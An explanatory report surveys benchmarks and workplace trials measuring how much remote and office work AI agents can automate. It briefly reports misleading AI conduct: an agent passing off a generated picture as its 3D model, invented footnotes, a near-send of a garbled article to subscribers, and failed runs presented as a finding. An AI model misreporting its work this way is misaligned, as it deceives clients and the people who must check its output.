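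A judge reads the brief, compares the AI's version with the professional's, and decides whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. To pass, it has to satisfy the brief at least as well as the professional's version. Judges excuse small flaws that the professional's version also has, such as a minor label missing from a floor plan. Three judges vote on each project, and the automation rate is the share of projects that the AI passes. The researchers first tried detailed checklists, but a design could meet every item and still look amateurish.

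The judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but they would have agreed about as often by chance because almost all the work tested at launch failed. Two judges who each passed 3% of the work at random would agree about 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²).

The researchers' own checks are better evidence. They re-examined every project that the judges had passed. Two researchers also judged 50 random cases and found no acceptable work that the judges had failed, though a sample that small still allows for an error rate of up to 5.8%. At that rate, the judges would have wrongly failed about 14 of the best agent's 234 failed projects, and its score should have been 8% instead of 2.5%.

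Judges were asked to spend no more than 20 minutes on each project. That was enough time in 2025, when a typical failure was an eight-second video for a client who wanted eight minutes. Across about 400 evaluations, Mazeika and colleagues found that 46% of the AI deliverables were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% included corrupted files. Some had several of these faults. Better work takes longer to check, and the researchers expected the judges to agree less often as AI improved.

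### Results up to November 2026

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the results from July 2026. The latest results come from Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026), which takes them from Anthropic's own comparison of the models. The last column converts each rate into a number of projects.

| Agent | Reported | Automation rate | Projects passed, of 240 |
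|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Opus 4.6 | Before July 2026 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% | 50 |
| Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

Newer models don't always do better. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.25%, behind much older systems.

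Some reports, including Clark's *Import AI 464* (2026), give Fable 5's score as 16.1%. The Decoder explains that the judges had evaluated only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. Fable 5 had passed 35 of them, or 16.1%. It would have scored 14.6% if it had failed all 22 remaining projects. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), the missing projects were spread evenly over fields and levels of difficulty, so the partial score was probably a fair estimate. The current figure of 15.8% matches 38 passes out of 240, which would mean that Fable 5 passed three of the remaining 22.

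Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard states that the automation rate has no confidence interval. That is reasonable for describing how an agent did on these 240 projects, but estimating how it would do on other projects of the same kind requires accounting for sampling error. For an agent that passed 38 of the 240, the standard error is √(0.158 × 0.842 ÷ 240), or about 2.4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the pass rate, from about 11% to 20%. For Fable 5.2, the same calculation gives about 35% to 48%.

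Fable 5.2's lead is therefore far too large to be luck. Opus 5.5's one-project lead over GPT-6 Astra could easily be chance, as could the five-project gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

To stop developers from training on the test, the researchers published only ten projects and kept 230 private. The published rates seem to include the public ten, because they only fit whole numbers of projects out of 240 (the lowest, 0.83%, is two projects). Scale Labs, however, describes the private set as the one used for scoring. An agent that passed all ten public projects only because it had seen them in training would gain just 4.2 percentage points.

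### How much of the rise came from the set-up

At launch, agents using Scale AI's own desktop set-up had one hour per project by default. Mazeika and colleagues report that no agent spent more than $30 on a project and that the average was $2.34. This means the agents usually stopped early, with work that a client would have rejected.

For the July results, the Center for AI Safety gave the agents far more resources. It ran Anthropic's models in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex CLI, coding agents that developers already use, and added a tool for clicking, typing and taking screenshots. Each agent worked on a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs, such as Blender for 3D models and Audacity for sound. Each had up to 24 hours per project and a powerful graphics processor if the work needed one.

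The researchers also added a second agent as a critic, because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work. The critic opens the files, compares them with the brief and sends the work back. The first agent revises it until the critic accepts it or the project reaches its spending limit. The limit was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more.

The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore reflects both better models and a better set-up. Nobody has published results for the 2025 models in the 2026 set-up, which would separate the two effects. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 are easier to compare because both ran in Claude Code with the same tools and a critic. Fable 5 passed almost twice as many projects, but it had three times the budget.

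Improvements in the set-up can reasonably count as progress towards the milestone, because an employer would use the best set-up available. But an employer would also care about the cost, which the automation rate does not include. The $150 limit is three-quarters of what the median project cost when a person did it.

Suppose a client lets the AI try first and hires a freelancer if the work isn't good enough. If checking the work takes 20 minutes at $60 an hour, each attempt costs $20 plus the cost of running the AI. The client saves money on average only if the AI's success rate is higher than the total cost of an attempt divided by the freelancer's fee.

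| Freelancer's fee | Break-even success rate if the AI spends $50 | Break-even success rate if the AI spends $150 |
|---|---|---|
| $200 (median project) | 35% | 85% |
| $633 (average project) | 11% | 27% |

Neither Opus 4.8 nor Fable 5 would have saved this client money if it had reached its spending limit, even at the average fee. A 41.3% success rate would save money on the $633 project at either level of spending, but on the $200 project only if running the AI cost less than about $63. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the new version costs less per token than the one before, but the saving also depends on how many tokens a project takes.

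This calculation assumes that AI passes expensive projects as often as cheap ones, which wasn't true at launch. The six projects that Manus passed were worth $1,720 in total, an average of $287, which was less than half the average for all projects. Its score was 1.2% by project value, compared with 2.5% by number of projects.

Mazeika and colleagues also use a measure that includes cost, called "autoflation". It is the percentage by which the total bill for the projects falls if each goes to the cheapest worker, human or AI, who can do it acceptably. For example, if freelancers charge $100, $200 and $700 for three projects, and an AI can do only the first, for $20, the bill falls from $1,000 to $920. The automation rate is 33%, but autoflation is 8%. The measure leaves out money spent on failed attempts, so it in effect assumes the client knows beforehand which projects the AI can do.

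### A bathroom that existed only in the picture

In one project, the client supplied a scanned floor plan, site photographs and some measurements. The client wanted a clean floor plan with dimensions, furniture layout options, and realistic pictures of the redesigned bathroom. An architect would normally build a 3D model of the room and produce the pictures from it, so that the pictures match the measurements.

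GPT-5.5 submitted a 3D model made of misshapen, untextured blocks, along with an attractive picture of a bathroom. It had made the picture with an image generator, and the picture didn't show the model, so a client who relied on the picture to order a bathtub might find that the bathtub didn't fit.

Fable 5 did better on this project, with a more accurate plan and a more detailed model, but the Center for AI Safety says a client would not have accepted its work either. A client would also have rejected its engagement ring, which looked good at first but had flaws in the prongs that hold the stone.

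### Why people still do the judging

Human judging is slow and expensive, so the researchers tested whether an AI agent could do it instead. The AI judge opened both versions in the relevant programs, inspected them and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. People had accepted 3.3% of the work by four earlier agents, and the researchers adjusted the AI judge's strictness until it accepted about the same share. They then used it to judge work by two newer models.

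| Model | Passed by people | Passed by the AI judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

For GPT-5.5, the AI judge passed about 43 projects and people passed 15. So at least 28 of the AI judge's passes, or about two-thirds, were for work that people had rejected.

The Center for AI Safety's explanation is that judging a project requires the same skills as doing it. To spot the fake bathroom picture, a judge has to open the 3D file and look around the model, and AI agents are still poor at using 3D software. The critic may also have contributed, since work that agents revise until one AI is satisfied may appeal more to another AI than to a client.

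The AI judge was much better at ranking the models than at scoring them. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with the human one, so developers can use an AI judge to see whether a new version has improved. But its absolute scores are unreliable, and dividing them by two or three wouldn't fix them, because the overestimate was close to zero for the older models and could be different for future models. Anyone who sees a high score on this kind of test should check whether people did the judging.

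### Longer projects were not harder

When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they had taken the professional, the models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. The previous section's arithmetic on small errors suggests that AI should instead fail more often on longer projects, and METR's measure of progress is based on a similar assumption.

One reason is that the hours a job takes a person are a poor measure of how many steps an AI has to get right. Much of a digital artist's time may go into drawing, while current models can produce an image in minutes. Other jobs, such as transcribing music from a recording or testing a game that runs in real time, are quick for a professional but too hard for current models.

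The evidence that the pass rate doesn't change with project length is weak, because the models passed so few projects. If the 240 projects were split into four equal groups by length, and length made no difference, an agent that passed 15.8% overall would pass nine or ten in each group. The 95% range for each group would run from about 7% to 25%, so a modest decline could easily go undetected. Length might also matter within each field even if it doesn't matter overall, since the long projects may be in fields where AI is strong.

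The kind of work seems to matter more than its length, so for now forecasters shouldn't assume that AI that can do eight-hour programming tasks can also do any remote project that takes a day.

### What the index leaves out

Mazeika and colleagues started with all 64 categories of work on Upwork and ended up with projects in 23 of them. They excluded work that inherently involves talking to the client, such as tutoring, and work that needs a team, such as project management. They also excluded open-ended contracts, where a client keeps somebody on for months. Finally, they excluded work that is too hard to judge right away, such as improving a website's position in search results, which can take months to confirm.

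Even in the projects that remain, the AI does not have to deal with a client. The freelancers who had already finished the work supplied the briefs, and the researchers made sure they contained everything necessary. At launch, the agents' instructions included "Do not ask any questions". Real clients often don't know what they want until they see a first draft, so a good freelancer spends time finding out. The index doesn't test this, or whether an agent learns a client's preferences from one project to the next. Mazeika and colleagues accept that an AI could score 100% and still do worse than people at the kinds of work they left out.

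Excluding content writing and related categories makes the index harder. The researchers left them out because AI could already do many of those projects, so including them would have revealed little. If they had added 60 writing projects and Fable 5.2 had passed 90% of them, its score would have been 51% instead of 41.3%.

The mix of work is also very different from that of remote jobs. The largest categories in the index include video, graphic design, computer-aided design, game development, audio and architecture, while most of the 50 jobs in the sample described earlier would be office jobs. For example, a hypothetical AI that passed 30% of design and media projects and 70% of office projects would score 38% on a test where 80% of the projects were design and media, but 66% on a test where 90% were office work. Real agents do score much higher on some tests of office work, partly because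 of this difference in the mix of work.

Hinchcliffe is therefore right to warn that 41.3% is not the share of the world's jobs that AI will remove. It also isn't the share of remote jobs that AI can do, which could be higher or lower. The index is probably too low because it leaves out office work, but leaving out clients, colleagues and months of continuous work pushes it too high.

Most of the Remote Labor Index's projects are private, so outsiders can't easily check how well it measures what it is meant to measure. Epoch AI reviews benchmarks and grades them as verified or flawed when it has enough information (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). On its *Remote Labor Index* page, Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Not enough info".

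## Testing AI on professional tasks and office software

In autumn 2025, the best agent passed 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. On GDPval, which OpenAI published at about the same time, the best model matched or beat an experienced professional on 47.6% of tasks. Both tests use work that people are paid to do on computers, so the reason for the gap matters to anyone tracking the remote-work milestone. GDPval and several newer tests also cover office work, which the Remote Labor Index mostly leaves out.

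### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and, within each sector, the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages, 44 in all. An occupation counts as mostly digital if at least 60% of its tasks in O*NET are digital, after weighting for importance and frequency. This is looser than the milestone's idea of a remote job. The surveyor in the earlier example, who can do three tasks out of four remotely, would qualify if the tasks had equal weight. The actual list includes concierges and police supervisors, so GDPval tests the computer-based part of some jobs that nobody could do from home.

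Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the 1,320 tasks, basing them on their own work. A retail manager's tasks, for example, include revenue forecasts and presentations for executives. Each task has a request, usually some reference files, and the professional's own finished work. In the 220 tasks that OpenAI released publicly, the median task took five hours and was worth about $175. The median task on the Remote Labor Index was worth slightly more, at $200, but took more than twice as long.

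Another expert from the same occupation then ranks the AI's work against the professional's without knowing which is which. The blinding was imperfect, because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally identified itself by name. The experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so a single comparison is weak evidence, but Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine per task for each model.

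Claude Opus 4.1 achieved the 47.6%. By December 2025, the win rate discussed in *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) was 70.9%, and the top model in an updated set of results reached roughly 74%. Newer scores are hard to find. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for its September 2026 model, lists dozens of scores but none for GDPval. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* noted that one of OpenAI's own tests of economic work was missing, presumably GDPval. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, ran the tasks in September 2026 and found that Astra needed 24 turns per task, compared with 60 for Claude Fable 5.1, but turns measure efficiency rather than quality. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking* page now lists its version of GDPval outside its main index.

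The time needed to check the AI's work limits how much time a high win rate saves. On average, a professional took 404 minutes to do one of the public tasks, and GPT-5 took four or five. But an expert needed 109 minutes to judge the result, and GPT-5 won only 39% of the time. If the professional does the task from scratch whenever the model loses, the average comes to 360 minutes, a saving of 11%. At a win rate of 70.9%, the average would be 231 minutes. If the model always won, each task would still take about 113 minutes, nearly all of it checking. To save more time than that, a firm would have to trust the AI enough to check less.

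### Agents' Last Exam

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) designed *Agents' Last Exam* to cover more fields and do without human judges. Their team, led from the University of California, Berkeley, asked more than 250 specialists for projects they had already completed, often over days or weeks. The team turned these into 1,490 tasks in 55 fields and made 150 of the tasks public.

Code does nearly all the scoring by comparing the agent's files with the expert's. Many tasks have a condition that the work must meet to score above zero. For example, instructions for a milling machine score zero if the tool would collide with something. Otherwise, the score depends on how accurate the finished surface would be.

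Automatic scoring limits what the test can include. Sun and colleagues would reject "Design an RPG game with monsters", because code can't be used to judge whether the game is good. They would accept a request to rebuild a particular existing game, because code can play both versions with the same moves and compare them. Scoring this way makes the results easy to reproduce, but it leaves out jobs where the client can't say exactly what the result should be, including a lot of design work and most strategy work.

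At launch in June 2026, the best system was OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, which got full marks on 24.0% of the public tasks. Claude Code running Fable 5 got 22.0%. The difference is three tasks out of about 150 and could easily be chance.

| Difficulty | Full marks, Codex with GPT-5.5 | Average score, with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest tasks | 38.1% | 64.7 |
| One or more from every field | 22.7% | 36.0 |
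| Hardest tasks | 0% | 11.2 |

The agents often did a good part of a project and then got something wrong. Sun and colleagues attributed about three-quarters of Claude Opus 4.7's failures to misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach, rather than to carrying out a sound plan badly. The agents also avoided specialist software. About a third of the public tasks are meant for programs with a graphical interface, but agents tended to write a quick script instead.

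Spending more didn't reliably improve results. Running the public tasks cost about $2,400 with Fable 5 in Claude Code and $87 with Composer 2.5 in the coding tool Cursor. The cheaper system still got full marks on 20.4% of the tasks.

The newest figures come from OpenAI, which reports 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also reports 48.7% for Fable 5, which Sun and colleagues scored at 22.0%, so the two evaluations must differ in their scoring, tasks or set-up. Comparing them therefore doesn't show that the best score has more than doubled since June. Partial credit may explain much of the gap, since Fable 5's average score at launch, weighted by the number of tasks at each level, works out at about 40. The safe comparison is within OpenAI's table, where Astra is 10.6 points ahead of Fable 5.

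### Office files

*OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to a junior office job. Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu collected 1,715 requests from office workers and kept 100 that involve long work on documents, spreadsheets, presentations or PDFs. Each comes with the time it took a person (2.3 hours on average) and an estimated market price ($6.86 on average). That is about $3 an hour, far less than the freelancers on the Remote Labor Index charged, so an AI has to be very cheap to compete.

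Code first checks that the file opens and that a user could edit and use it. A file that fails any of these checks scores zero. A file that passes earns points for each requirement it meets and loses points for damage. For example, if an AI earns 12 of a task's 20 points but loses 4 for deleting a table, it scores 8 out of 20, or 40%.

In the first results, from July 2026, the best model, GLM-5.2, scored 17.91 out of 100, compared with 27.79 for junior workers. Zhou and colleagues based the human score on the best of at least two people's attempts at each task, but people still scored zero on 29% of tasks. GLM-5.2 achieved 64% of the human score at 22% of the cost, and Qwen3.7-Plus scored nearly as well at 3% of the cost. All five models were Chinese, so the results don't show how GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would compare with a junior worker.

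### Working through a screen

Aschenbrenner expected computer use to be the easiest of his three gaps to close. The best-known test of computer use is OSWorld (2024), which has 369 short tasks on an ordinary desktop, such as changing a setting or editing a spreadsheet. A script checks whether the computer ends up in the right state. People completed about 72% of the tasks, and the best model at launch completed about 12%.

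Models have since become good at tasks like these, but not at long ones. Zhou and colleagues ran one model, Kimi K2.6, in three ways on OSWorld's office tasks and on tasks of their own.

| What the agent could use | OSWorld office tasks | OmegaUse-OfficeVal |
|---|---|---|
| Screen, mouse and keyboard only | 68.90 | 0.78 |
| Code only | 55.62 | 14.41 |
| Both | 77.58 | 13.77 |

The two columns use different scoring, so only the order within each is comparable. Clicking worked better than coding on short tasks, but on tasks that take a person two hours, an agent that could only click achieved almost nothing, probably because small errors in where it clicked added up. This needn't matter for many office jobs, since an employer doesn't care whether the AI clicks or writes code, but it does matter where the work depends on a program that code can't easily access.

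*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) replaces the short tasks with long ones in which an agent has to carry information between programs. According to Zhou and colleagues, it has 108 tasks, and the median one takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. OpenAI reports scores of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, at roughly 40 minutes per task, and 70.2% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI has since released a successor, which it describes in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* as better still at using computers.

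Astra's 72.6% is almost the same as the human score on the original OSWorld, but this doesn't mean that Astra has reached human level, because the tasks are different and the newer figure includes partial credit and covers only tasks that work without internet access. With partial credit, an agent that met seven out of ten requirements on every task would score 70% without finishing any of them.

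### Colleagues to message

In all of these tests, the agent works alone with its files. TheAgentCompany, from 2024, was an early attempt to simulate a workplace. It set up a small imitation software company with its own websites, shared files and chat system, and used AI models to play the colleagues. Some of the 175 tasks could only be finished by asking a colleague for information. The best agent at launch completed 24% of the tasks, and by 2025 a newer model had completed about 30%.

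Those scores are too old to show how well current models perform. The design is still relevant because following up with colleagues to get missing figures is a normal part of most remote jobs. Its main weakness is that an AI colleague is probably easier to deal with than a human one, who may be busy and forget the question.

### Why GDPval and the Remote Labor Index disagree

The usual explanation is that GDPval's tasks have more detailed instructions. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* contrasts them with the "underspecified" briefs that freelancers get. Some evidence supports this. The experts rated 89% of GDPval's tasks as well specified. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find a number or how to format the result, GPT-5 did worse, mostly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

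But Windfall Trust overstates the contrast, because the Remote Labor Index's briefs were also complete, and the instructions didn't cause faults such as corrupted files. The level of detail in the instructions probably accounts for part of the gap, but not most of it.

The kind of work each benchmark tests is a better explanation. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as covering tasks that many professions share, such as writing, searching the web and administration, where models were already strong. This description understates GDPval's range a little, since it also includes some video and engineering files, but the Remote Labor Index clearly leans more towards design and media.

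As a rough calculation, suppose that in 2025 AI could pass 47.6% of GDPval-like projects and nothing else. It would then score 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index if about 13 of the index's 240 projects were GDPval-like. The actual number is probably higher, because the index includes data dashboards and similar projects. The mix of work therefore probably doesn't explain all of the gap between the two scores, but it could explain most of it.

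The mix of tasks in a benchmark matters largely because different tasks require different software. An agent can produce a contract or a spreadsheet by writing code, without looking at a screen, but to animate a character it has to use a 3D program and look at the result. Agents avoided working this way in Agents' Last Exam. GDPval mostly doesn't require it, because it excludes tasks that need proprietary software.

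GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both sample remote work unevenly. When Sun and colleagues sorted older benchmarks into their 55 fields, GDPval covered 16 and the Remote Labor Index 14. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, consider broad coverage a mistake. Their test, GDPx, skips fields such as government and real estate in favour of ones where expensive AI is worth paying for, such as chip design and quantitative trading. That choice makes sense for comparing the strongest models, but it would be wrong for the remote-work milestone because most remote workers have more ordinary jobs.

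The last difference is the standard. GDPval's experts say which piece of work they prefer, whereas the judges on the Remote Labor Index decide whether a client would accept the AI's version. Acceptance appears to be the lower bar, based on GDPval's data, although people often assume it is the higher one. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review the tasks GPT-5 had lost. These experts rated about 29% of the losses as bad or catastrophic, and their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". GPT-5 lost 61% of the time, so about 18% of its work was unusable. If GDPval had counted all usable work as a pass, GPT-5 would have scored about 82% instead of 39%.

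The difference in standards therefore doesn't explain why scores on the Remote Labor Index were so low, though it can change how a particular piece of work is judged.

### One presentation, three verdicts

Suppose a shop owner wants a 12-slide presentation for her bank, with charts she can update each month. A professional produces a correct but crowded presentation with editable charts. An AI produces a well-written, attractive one with the same numbers, but its charts are pictures, so she can't update them.

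GDPval's expert judges may well prefer the AI's version to the professional's, since they consider style and layout as well as accuracy. The same file would fail on the Remote Labor Index because it lacks the updatable charts the owner asked for, and so doesn't satisfy the brief as well as the professional's version.

Now suppose the AI makes the charts editable, but its slides are even more crowded than the professional's. The expert prefers the professional's version, but the owner would probably accept the AI's because it has everything she asked for.

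| AI's version | Expert's preference (GDPval) | Client's acceptance (Remote Labor Index) | Code that checks for editable charts first (OmegaUse-OfficeVal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handsome, charts are pictures | Probably passes | Fails | Zero |
| Crowded, charts are editable | Probably fails | Probably passes | Loses little or nothing |

Acceptance is a more useful standard than preference for judging whether AI has reached the milestone, because an employer can accept work that is slightly worse than an expert's if it is much cheaper. Preference is more useful for comparing models.

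### What a high score would mean for a remote job

The construction firm's bookkeeper, with 20 recurring tasks, shows what each test can and can't establish.

| High score on | What the AI could probably do for the firm | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Write a good quarterly report from files that somebody has picked out | Whether it could find the right files itself |
| Agents' Last Exam | Carry out a long procedure with a definite right answer, such as closing the year's accounts | How it handles work with no single right answer |
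| OmegaUse-OfficeVal | Return a usable spreadsheet at a known cost | Anything outside ordinary office files |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Move between the bank's website, the accounts program and email | Whether it finishes tasks or only gets most of the way, if the score includes partial credit |
| TheAgentCompany | Ask a site manager for missing receipts | Whether a real site manager would answer |
| Remote Labor Index | Complete a one-off project from a clear brief | Routine office work, and clients who change their minds |

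An AI could do well on all six and still not be ready to replace the bookkeeper. Suppose each of the 20 tasks comes up once a week, and the AI matches an expert on 74% of them, as the best model did on GDPval. About five tasks a week would be done worse than the expert's version. If 29% of those were unusable, as with GPT-5, the firm would get one or two unusable pieces of work a week, and someone would have to find them.

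## Testing whether AI can hold a job

A few people have tried AI out in a job, either by handing it part of their own work or by putting it in charge of a small business. These trials are mostly small and informal, but they require things that benchmarks usually leave out, such as remembering what the business ordered last month.

### A researcher's own job

In early 2026, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, picked three tasks from his own work and spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get AI agents to do each one. A task counted as done only if he would use the result. None of the agents met that standard, as he explains in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026).

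| Task | Best result | When Ho gives even odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the interactive web page for an economic model | A working page with wrong predictions and missing features | Late 2027 |
| Write a newsletter article from supplied survey data | A readable draft that Ho would rather rewrite from scratch | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | The main text on one site, with invented footnotes | Mid-2028 |

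The economic model has more than 40 parameters and is awkward to solve. Claude Code had the academic paper, the original page and a description of each graph. It quickly built a version that looked right, but that version's forecasts of economic growth were far from the real model's.

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the article, but its first draft had no graphs and left out some of the survey questions. Ho then gave it about 40 comments over two rounds, as colleagues would for him. The revisions fixed some problems and introduced others.

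The third task, two hours of tedious copying, went worst. Claude's browser extension couldn't copy the whole document, so it began reading the page one screenshot at a time. ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled article to more than 10,000 subscribers.

METR's task lengths give a rough check on Ho's date for the third task. At the time, the best models succeeded half the time on software tasks of about five hours. The 40- to 100-fold reduction for work done through a screen brings that down to three to eight minutes. Reaching two hours takes four to five doublings. At the two doublings a year that Ho assumes, that is 2 to 2.7 years, which gives a date in 2028. At three doublings a year, it would be the second half of 2027.

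Ho doesn't expect to lose his job when AI can do all three tasks, because he would spend his time on other things. For example, if Claude could write better podcast questions than his colleagues, they would still have to follow up on the guest's answers during the recording. He expects AI to do large parts of his job between 2027 and 2029 and the whole job a handful of years after that.

This was one person judging work he knew came from an AI, after less than an hour's effort on each task. Epoch AI has since run a more careful version. In Mantell and Stewart's description, six models each got 11 tasks, about as much context as a new hire would get, and their own workspace and Google account. They had one attempt and no help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that a human employee's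 work would have to meet.

This score gives partial credit, so it doesn't show how many tasks the AIs could finish. If a task has ten requirements and an AI has an independent 65% chance of meeting each one, it will meet all ten about 1% of the time. To finish half of such tasks, it would need about a 93% chance of meeting each requirement.

A decent junior researcher would probably have caught some of the mistakes. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and allowed them so few tokens that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what the models could do. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch AI's house style, but still produced a chart with too much information.

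Hong and colleagues had also removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Removing solved tasks lowers the average score, but the effect here was small. With the chart included as a twelfth task scored at 100%, the average would have been about 68%. Epoch AI tested six newer models in November 2026, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard for an employee.

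### Anthropic's remote-only researcher

In October 2024, Anthropic added a threshold to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's safety measures to what its models can do. A model would cross it by being able to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. The worry is that AI able to do AI research could speed up its own development so much that people couldn't make it safe in time.

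Anthropic first relied partly on benchmarks of research tasks, but its models came to do so well on most of them that the benchmarks could no longer rule much out. It also surveyed its own staff, and the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, a report released with that model in 2025, has a section on one such survey. By February 2026, when Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6, its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees.

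METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes a survey whose key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an "L4", Anthropic's grade for an entry-level researcher, within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. Eleven of the 16 participants chose "unlikely", which the form defined as a chance below 50%. Anthropic contacted the five who answered differently, and four of them then agreed that it was unlikely. Anthropic said these four had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. The fifth never answered the question directly. Anthropic nevertheless reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, and METR expected it to correct this.

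The biggest problem was that the lowest answer on the form, "unlikely", included chances as high as 40%. If all 16 people had thought there was a 40% chance of crossing a safety threshold within three months, they would all have ticked "unlikely", and the result would have looked like a unanimous no, even though a 40% chance is not reassuring. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write any percentage.

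Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so the follow-ups could only lower the count. On the form, Anthropic called the survey a main input for ruling the threshold in or out, and one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Based on its earlier trial with programmers, METR also doubted that people can accurately judge how much AI affects their own work. Respondents had a conflict of interest too, since a "yes" would mean extra obligations for their employer.

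Still, it would be a mistake to dismiss the survey. The respondents know what a junior researcher does all day, including the parts nobody has written down, and Anthropic's benchmarks had mostly stopped being informative. Colleagues can also allow for improvements to the scaffold, which a fixed test can't. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it relied on its own evaluations and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a field of research. (METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review. It made no redactions.)

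By then Anthropic had also widened the question to whether a model can fully automate the activities needed for research and development in "key domains". In its February 2026 report, it treated AI research as an early proxy for the rest. Staff were still asked about the entry-level researcher. METR thought the proxy was probably reasonable but wanted an argument for it. It also pointed out that full automation may be too late a warning, because research could already be moving dangerously fast if AI did all the engineering and ran and analysed all the experiments while people only chose the direction.

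The survey can't say anything about the stronger models that Anthropic has released since. Anthropic itself expected such assessments to become "substantially more ambiguous".

### Rating research one task at a time

A single yes-or-no survey question gives little warning, because the answer may change suddenly from "no" to "yes". Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes tracking the parts of the job instead. The official O\*NET database is too vague for this. Its entry for computer scientists includes analysing problems to develop "solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything an AI researcher does.

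The June 2026 proposal divides the work of a leading AI company into six categories and more than 60 tasks. One category includes monitoring a training run and fixing problems as they appear. The researchers split a task when its parts seemed likely to be automated at very different times. They then rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At 3, AI does large parts of the task under close direction, and at 4 it does most of the task while a person supervises and approves the result.

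Anthropic could use such a list to ask staff about tasks they did last week. Those questions are easier to answer than whether a model could replace a colleague in three months. But an average rating would be misleading. If all 60 tasks are rated 4, people still supervise everything. If 48 are rated 5 and 12 are rated 0, the average is also 4, but AI does four-fifths of the tasks alone and people do the rest without it. Anyone using the scale should publish the number of tasks at each level.

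The ratings are the researchers' judgement, and they admit the list could miss tasks or include some that AI wouldn't need. For example, an AI may not have to write a memo to share its results with other AIs. The list also leaves out any part of the job that isn't a task.

### A café, a shop and a simulated office

Andon Labs, a start-up that studies how AI behaves when running real businesses, opened a café in Stockholm in April 2026. The café's manager is an AI agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. Mona does the job remotely. It hires the baristas who make the coffee, orders supplies and sends instructions over Slack.

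Mona was good at setting up the café. According to Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, it arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, got a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. The daily routine went much worse. It ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and some days it ordered bread too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove, according to Andon Labs, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*. When staff pointed this out, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they said the eggs would probably explode.

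By mid-May, the AI-run café in Stockholm had taken in $5,700 and spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, partly on setup. It was still unprofitable in November. In *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, Tuutti (2026) reports that customers made fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days running the AI cost at least as much as the café earned in revenue.

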